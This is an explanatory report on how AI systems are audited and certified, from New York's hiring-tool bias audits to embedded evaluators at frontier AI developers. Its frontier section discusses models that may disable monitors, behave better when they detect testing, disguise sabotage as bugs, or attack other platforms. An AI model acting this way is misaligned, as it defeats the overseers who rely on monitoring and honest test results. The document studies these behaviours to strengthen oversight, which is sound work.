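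Since then, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has become the agency's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). To reach employers that publish nothing, though, the agency would have to search for them, which it had declined to do in its reply to the Comptroller. As late as August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described what could happen to employers "if" DCWP carried out the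 recommendations.

Lawmakers have responded too. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Hoodline also reported on a bill to create an AI oversight office with its own complaint portal. Connecticut drew on New York's bias audit law for its own law, which takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices but not bias audits. Connecticut courts may still consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

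### Auditors inside the company

Outsiders can't see which hiring tools the retailer uses or how much weight the scores carry, but its internal auditors can. Internal auditors check how an organisation governs itself and manages its risks. They report to the board, so the managers whose work they examine can't easily suppress the findings. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such auditors could do at the developers of frontier models.

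Auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves and whether its safeguards block harmful outputs. They would also examine the systems around the model: who can use it before release, whether monitoring detects misuse, and how well the company protects the weights from theft. Finally, they would look at governance, including who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board.

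Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and delay releases the most. They also go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Governance reviews are cheaper and stay valid longer. The paper's case for covering all three levels is strong, since a model that behaves perfectly in tests can still do harm if someone steals it.

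Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December 2025, that assurance at these companies covered organisation-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many of the developers have signed, requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify who does the work, so a company could use its own staff, hire an outside firm, or put an internal head of audit in charge of outside specialists. Outsiders are usually more independent, but giving them technical access increases the risk of leaks.

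Internal audit is a first-party check however a company arranges it. Having the auditors report to the board helps only if the board is willing to overrule management, which may be difficult at a company whose founder still runs it. Companies also don't normally publish internal audit reports. An internal auditor might well discover that the retailer's software rejects disabled applicants and get it fixed, but a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether anyone had checked.

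### Can a narrow audit do harm?

Some critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives a system credibility it hasn't earned, a problem they call "audit washing". New York provides several examples. When Local Law 144 took effect there, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit didn't state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

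Defenders of audits can reply that lawmakers can fix these faults by changing the rules on scope and reporting. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which address these problems. Under them, auditors would cover more groups, such as disabled and older applicants, explain whose data they used, and show how far missing data could change the result. They would also follow published guidelines in reaching their verdicts. A central public archive would keep every version of an audit. Some employers and auditors now overwrite last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Even today's narrow audits have some value, since without them outsiders would not know that about half of those published contain a ratio below 0.8.

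This reply is convincing for misleading audits but less so for missing ones. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a covered tool, but an employer that has decided its tool isn't covered would register nothing. The city could close this gap by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement of how much weight the score carries. DCWP could then check some of these statements against the employers' hiring records.

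## Who checks the auditors?

New York City's audit law requires the auditor of a hiring tool to be independent, but not to hold any qualification. In older industries, a certifier tests a product or organisation against the requirements set out in a standard and issues a certificate. An accreditor, usually a single official body in each country, in turn tests the certifier. A certifier that passes something it should have failed can lose its accreditation or have to pay compensation. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits medical laboratories, so a patient can rely on a blood test without knowing anything about the laboratory.

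In AI, this chain is nearly complete for how an organisation manages its systems, but mostly missing for the systems themselves. Yet in a UK poll that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they can reach the market.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, it covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. A certificate is therefore evidence about the organisation's management of AI and does not prove that any particular model is safe.

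Suppose the vendor of the retailer's hiring software applies for a certificate. The certifier will check that the vendor has a procedure for assessing risks such as bias, that staff follow it and that managers look at the results. It won't calculate the software's impact ratio, and the standard sets no minimum ratio. A vendor whose software selects women at half the rate of men could in principle record the problem, decide to accept the risk and still get the certificate.

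Several of the 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed between November 2024 and February 2025 were sceptical of the standard for this reason. One auditor said a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". Others found it so general that two assessors in the same industry might interpret it differently. Still, checking the management system has an advantage over testing the model. Customers may learn nothing from a March test about the version the vendor releases in June, whereas a vendor with a good procedure will test both versions.

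To be accredited, certifiers of any management system must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires them to be competent, impartial and consistent. In 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for those that certify AI management systems, aimed at their technical competence. The addition makes sense because someone who has spent twenty years inspecting quality procedures in factories will know how to check that a vendor tests for bias, but may not know whether the test is any good.

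The accreditors have made progress too. According to UKAS, seven certifiers were close to accreditation in September 2025 and another twelve were applying. Its assessors were observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI (2025), a British standards and certification company, announced in November that it was the first to be accredited. LRQA has since announced its accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported a third, ISOQAR's, in March.

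Individuals can now get an accredited certificate as well. Since August 2026, UKAS has accredited the certification company PECB (2026) to certify people who implement or audit management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A year earlier, the UK government had found no certificate in AI assurance that came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

Accreditation is voluntary, however. A certifier can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it, so a careful customer has to look up the certifier as well as the certificate.

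### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act applies to the AI product itself, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

Under the first route, called internal control, the provider assesses itself. It confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity.

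The second route is assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved for this work. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and later carries out further audits. It can ask for the training data, run its own tests and, if all other checks are insufficient, get access to the model itself.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, worked out which systems take which route:

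| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the EU's own common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics, with exceptions for police, immigration and asylum authorities | A notified body |
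| AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices | The outside assessor that the product's own law requires, who must also check the AI Act's requirements |

The vendors of the retailer's hiring software and the bank's credit-scoring model can therefore approve their own products. If either vendor substantially changes its system, it has to repeat the assessment, but it can again do so without anyone from outside the company.

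Jacobs and colleagues object mainly to the last row. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product already needed an outside assessment, even though adding AI may be what makes it dangerous. Their example is custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill the patient. Custom-made devices are largely exempt from outside assessment, so this software is not classed as high-risk. For some other products, an outsider examines the design but does not audit the company's quality management, which is the opposite of the approach under ISO/IEC 42001. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a professional interest in outside assessment, but this criticism follows from the text of the law.

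Both routes work best with harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing to turn the Act's broad requirements into precise ones. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission first asked for these standards by April 2025, but they were late, which is one reason *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. Without standards, a provider that assesses itself also has to decide what the law means, for example how accurate a system must be when the Act requires only an "appropriate" level.

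Providers of biometric systems have a worse problem, because the lack of standards forces them to use a notified body. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only notified bodies may carry out these assessments. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that countries can't start to designate them for AI until the EU and national governments have adopted further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, none has been designated yet. For AI in medical devices, where the duties begin in August 2028, that would leave about a year and a half to appoint the assessors and then assess the products. Team-NB has an interest in quick designation for its members, but in October 2025 it already expected a shortage of assessors to hinder the Act, as *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported.

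The EU's chain is stronger on paper. Accreditors across Europe recommend that notified bodies for AI meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because notified bodies do more than audit management systems. The Act also requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and to carry liability insurance, and national authorities can suspend or withdraw their designation. But these rules will not protect a rejected job applicant, because notified bodies do not assess hiring software.

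### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK has no general AI law requiring companies to seek assurance, so its government is trying to improve a voluntary market. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government counts 524 companies in this market, with about 12,500 workers, and values it at £1.01 billion for 2024 in gross value added (what an industry produces minus what it buys in). The government says the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down.

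That forecast would require the market to grow about 30% a year for eleven years. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, repeats the forecast but also quotes a director of the trade association techUK, who expects only six-fold growth over the next decade. Both figures cover much more than independent checks, because third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

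The government identified four barriers:

- **Quality.** Customers can't tell which services are good. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** Assurance firms struggle to recruit. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that they train auditors in-house, because the available courses are expensive and of little practical use.
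- **Information access.** Assessors often can't get what they need, which varies by service. For some, documents are enough, while others require the model's inner workings.
- **Innovation.** Testing methods lag behind the systems, and the market gives firms little reason to invest in better ones.

The government promised an £11 million fund for the last of these. For information access, it pointed to a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which assessors test a model inside a secure environment so neither side has to reveal its secrets.

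The government considered three models for ensuring quality. The first is to certify or register individual professionals. They could earn a certificate through training, or a regulated authority could assess their existing skills and experience and add them to a register, as happens with dentists. The second is to certify processes, so that a firm could show that its bias audit method meets a standard. The third is to accredit firms, as UKAS does.

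The government chose the first for the near term because it thought the market was too immature for the others. Best practice is still changing, and a certificate for a process might suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has deterred many firms. Accreditation needs standards, and few exist so far.

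These objections are fair, but most also apply to certifying people. An examiner can't test whether someone audits AI well until the field agrees on what a good audit is. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that the work requires technical, legal and risk-management skills, but thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three. They recommended teams, which fit poorly with a scheme that certifies individuals and are expensive for small firms. Skills also go out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with less supervision, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Another said that plenty of experienced people didn't need another certificate. If those people don't get certified, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

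Groves and colleagues suggest modular certificates, so that an auditor could qualify in, say, technical testing and later add healthcare. This would deal with specialisation, but not with the lack of agreed methods.

Accountancy offers a partial answer. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reports that an existing assurance standard, ISAE 3000, can be applied to AI, but that people disagree about how sufficient it is. Accountants who use the standard already have a code of ethics and a professional body.

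The government promised a consortium to build the new profession. It launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, led by BCS and with an initial term of one year. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its first tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds a process for registering professionals and recommendations on data standards and on expanding the profession. All of these are due by mid-2027, when the first year ends. So far the consortium has members, a chair and a work plan, but it has not completed any of the tasks. O'Sullivan's *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the deputy president of BCS was still making the case for professionalisation.

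Politics may slow the work. In July the UK government announced that it would break up the department behind the roadmap and the consortium (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, called this a mistake and expects coordination to suffer now that three departments share the work. But the minister who launched the consortium is now Minister of State for AI and attends cabinet, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

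Several of the consortium's members also have a stake in what it decides. BCS registers IT professionals, BSI sells certification and UKAS accredits certifiers. When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify AI auditors, many interviewees suggested their own organisation. Some members have less to gain, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which co-published that study.

### The client pays

A profession also needs clients, and in a voluntary market they have to want the service. techUK says demand is growing, with investors asking for evidence of assurance before investing, insurers considering it when deciding on coverage, and buyers starting to write AI governance into contracts. Groves and colleagues interviewed someone at a multinational consultancy that had asked a supplier to get certified. The supplier found the process very demanding, but could then also do business with the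 consultancy's competitors.

Supporters of a market-led profession add that legal duties can go wrong. An interviewee complained that the auditing rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were so demanding that they had left the market almost entirely to the Big Four accountancy firms. Lawmakers can also write a poor measure into law, as New York did with the impact ratio. Most interviewees doubted that governments would require much assurance anyway, given the political move towards deregulation.

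However, Groves and colleagues report that UK regulators have found that demand for third-party assurance lags behind supply. Two of their interviewees thought that companies had too little incentive to seek assurance without regulation and liability. Another proposed mandatory annual audits from 2027, arguing that companies will comply in advance if they know someone will check their work every year. This interviewee works in auditing and would gain business from such a law, but the argument about incentives is still sound.

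Groves and colleagues use two examples from the car industry to show what markets can and can't do. Volvo introduced the three-point seatbelt in 1959, published evidence that it worked and waived its patent rights. Other manufacturers adopted it, and legislation followed. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that made their emissions look low during tests. A US government agency exposed the deception in 2015.

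The difference may lie in who gets hurt. A seatbelt protects the person who buys the car, so safety helps sell it, while diesel fumes mostly harm other people. Hiring software is more like the diesel engine, because the retailer buys it and applicants suffer from its mistakes. A retailer will pay to find out whether the software picks good staff, but has much less reason to pay for evidence that it rejects disabled applicants, especially if the applicants' lawyers might get hold of that evidence.

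A company that pays for an audit usually chooses the auditor too, and an auditor known for failing clients may soon lose business. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars make the same criticism of the EU's system, in which private assessors have contracts with the providers they assess. A legal duty to get an audit doesn't solve this problem. New York's law created demand for bias audits, but employers still choose and pay the auditors, and the city's weak enforcement gave nobody much reason to be strict.

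Accreditation helps somewhat. Each EU country has a single, non-profit accreditor, which is less likely than a certifier to lose customers to a more lenient rival. But an accreditor sees only a sample of a certifier's work, and it has no power over auditors who never apply for accreditation. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified professionals who break the rules. The British code of ethics will be voluntary, so an AI auditor who ignores it could keep working. Liability would also cover auditors outside these schemes, but an applicant rejected by an AI system normally has no contract with the auditor and would first have to find out that an audit took place.

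Changing who picks the auditor would be more direct. Groves and colleagues mention that in some other fields an institution such as a government appoints the auditor. The vendor of the hiring software could still pay for the audit, but an auditor who failed the software would not have to worry about losing the next contract.

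## Can outsiders verify what frontier AI companies say about their models?

Even a government-appointed auditor needs access to the evidence. An auditor can check much of how a hiring tool behaves with a table of applicants and their scores. Frontier AI developers make broader claims, such as that a model can't help an amateur make a virus or has never tried to get around the company's safeguards. The evidence for these claims is in training records, internal messages and logs, often from models the company hasn't released.

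*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than its ordinary users. Evaluators with greater access often saw only the final version, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests at that stage could not have caught this summer's attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument about timing is sound, although Apollo has an interest in making it, since it tests models for deception and wants to do more of this work inside companies.

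Developers also run many versions of a model at once and change them constantly. Staff may use a version with fewer safeguards than the public product, so an accurate audit of the public product can still miss the company's riskiest model.

Some risks have no agreed test. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. Tests can also mislead, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave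 better than usual.

### A proposal for frontier audits

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to run policy research at OpenAI. He now heads AVERI, which launched in January 2026 to develop such audits, according to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that have since agreed to work inside OpenAI.

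They define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". It covers misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. The auditor examines the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

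| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote use of several versions of the model, including its written reasoning; some internal documents; talks with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of training logs, records of past incidents and computing use, the model without its safeguards, and interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026 |
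| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Also the model's weights, full training data, internal messages about safety, and any process the auditor wants to examine | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, and unannounced inspections | Perhaps late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only the upper two levels are meant to catch a company that lies. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers.

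In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research recommends organising assessments around specific claims that an evaluator can verify or refute. For example, a developer might claim that no model has tried to subvert its safeguards while company staff were using it. Apollo plans to test a similar claim at OpenAI.

At AAL-1, the auditor can put the model in invented situations where it could switch off a monitor, and read its reasoning. She can also ask staff about who looks at the monitor's alerts. If she finds nothing, she can report that the model didn't attempt subversion in her tests, but she has to take the company's word for what happened in real use.

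At AAL-2, she might also get a random sample of logs from real use. If she checks 10,000 sessions and finds no attempts, a standard rule of thumb lets her be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the sample size, or 3 in 10,000. If staff ran 100 million sessions, there could still have been up to 30,000 attempts. She can learn more by planting fake attempts in the logs and seeing how many the company's automated search catches. But she is assuming that the company gave her logs from all its models.

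At AAL-3, an auditor can add up the company's computing use, which would expose a large model missing from the logs. She could then confirm the company's claim for every major model, as long as the company has not rigged the logging system. At AAL-4, she could confirm it even if the company were trying to deceive her.

The levels mainly measure how far the auditor has to trust the company, which is a different problem from whether she can trust the model. She could read a genuine log and still miss a model's sabotage if it looks like an ordinary bug and the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. Better access helps her catch such sabotage only if someone also develops better tests.

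Most of the proposal's conditions for independence come from financial auditing. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result. Audit firms should avoid relying heavily on one client, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on an audit. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company has to fund the audit. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion.

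Published reports should state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The company may correct factual errors and keep secrets out of the public version, but its board, and in some cases a regulator, should get the full report. The conclusions should lapse when their assumptions stop being true, for example because the company has changed the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

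Companies had already begun to give evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI didn't change METR's conclusions, but it had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR (2026) therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

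In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's access had begun. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

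In November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their terms in detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
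| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
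| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | One report, covering released models only |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's November report on Anthropic came out a week after its fieldwork ended.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a month. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. And if OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer in advance, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with her, which may well discourage her.

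The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about that model. The public has no other source of information about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

Of the other two assessors, METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the model's internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it does seem closer to consultancy than to a third-party check.

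Critics told NPR that this falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

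Anthropic's arrangement is better on paper, but it still depends on Anthropic. In September, before the company published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for these assessments, which avoids one conflict of interest, although it accepts access to the models and free use of them. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work may fear losing that permission, even if the company doesn't pay it.

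### What METR found at Anthropic

For METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written in August, not from the new access. They had agreed to do so before the company announced its new terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

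Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended) was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supported this with eight narrower claims, including that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have escaped notice.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Because its conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it will become less reassuring as models improve. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring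 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR did the work between August 12 and October 29, so most of it also came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

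METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

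It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes simply add up, a speed of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. A table in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see how large the gaps are, but they have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

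The access produced a correction that outsiders could not have made without it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

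Outside scrutiny can also help before the evaluators read anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Self-reporting, the EU's code and government testers

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, asks much less of companies. Its reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025, is a voluntary questionnaire about how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and governs itself. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare how companies respond to the same questions, and each company commits to a public position that somebody may later check. But the framework doesn't give anyone the access needed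 to check it. A company can truthfully answer that outside experts assess its models whether those experts had two days with a public product or four months with its training records.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

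The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company that would rather not have an evaluation little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

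After release, signatories also have to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning. The company sends the available outside reports to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial or security details. The Code therefore imposes a clearer duty and keeps the regulator better informed than the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it lets the company choose the evaluator and doesn't require any evaluator to work inside the company. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission outside audits from 2028.

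Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have examined models before release under agreements with developers. In 2024 they jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results. Such institutes don't need developers' money, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that METR lacks. Some have had more access than usual, including to models' reasoning and internal documents. But British law doesn't require developers to hand over their models, so the British institute also depends on their cooperation. A government may also want to keep a finding secret, for instance because it reveals a weakness that its spies could use.

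### Who decides what stays secret?

Companies have good reasons to control what evaluators publish. A report that explains how a tester got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Details of training and computing are valuable to competitors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. An evaluator who works at several companies could also accidentally carry secrets between them. Anthropic said its redactions in November targeted information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That concern should also matter to people who worry that AI is advancing too fast, since the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace might do the same for its rivals.

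Most of these are reasons to keep information from the public, but evaluators can still see it if they protect it properly. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies that plan to merge similarly use "clean teams", whose members can see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Software can protect both sides. In an AVERI pilot with Google, the company can't see the evaluator's test questions, so it can't train its model to pass them. Some of this technology is still immature. By January 2026, OpenMined's secure environment, which Anthropic and the British institute had tried, had run only on small systems that weren't in public use.

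Letting the company alone decide what counts as a secret is harder to justify. In both parts of Anthropic's August report that METR reviewed, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. This can happen even when a company acts in good faith. Examples of a monitoring system's failures are useful to attackers, so a company that removes them for security also makes its monitoring look better than it is.

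METR, Apollo and Transluce all have the right to disclose that redactions happened, but this is a partial remedy because readers still can't tell whether the missing material would have changed their minds. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, both within OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending disputes over access to an independent mediator. A mediator or regulator could also review redactions, comparing the full and public versions to check that the public one doesn't give a rosier picture.

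## How are AI failures detected and reported after release?

Evaluators usually examine a model before release, or for a few weeks at a time. Many failures happen later, in a bank, a hospital or a benefits office, and others can learn from them only if someone notices and reports them.

Suppose an update makes the retailer's hiring software mark down applicants who mention a disability. A reporting system would deal with this in five steps:

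1. Detect: someone notices the fault. A wrongful rejection looks like any other rejection, so the retailer has to compare rejection rates, or an applicant has to complain.
2. Decide whether the event counts: the vendor compares it with the definition of an incident in the law or in its own policy.
3. Notify: the vendor tells a regulator and the other employers that use the software.
4. Investigate: the vendor or the regulator finds the cause, perhaps a change in the training data.
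5. Share the lessons: other vendors learn to test their updates for the same fault.

### Compulsory reports and protected ones

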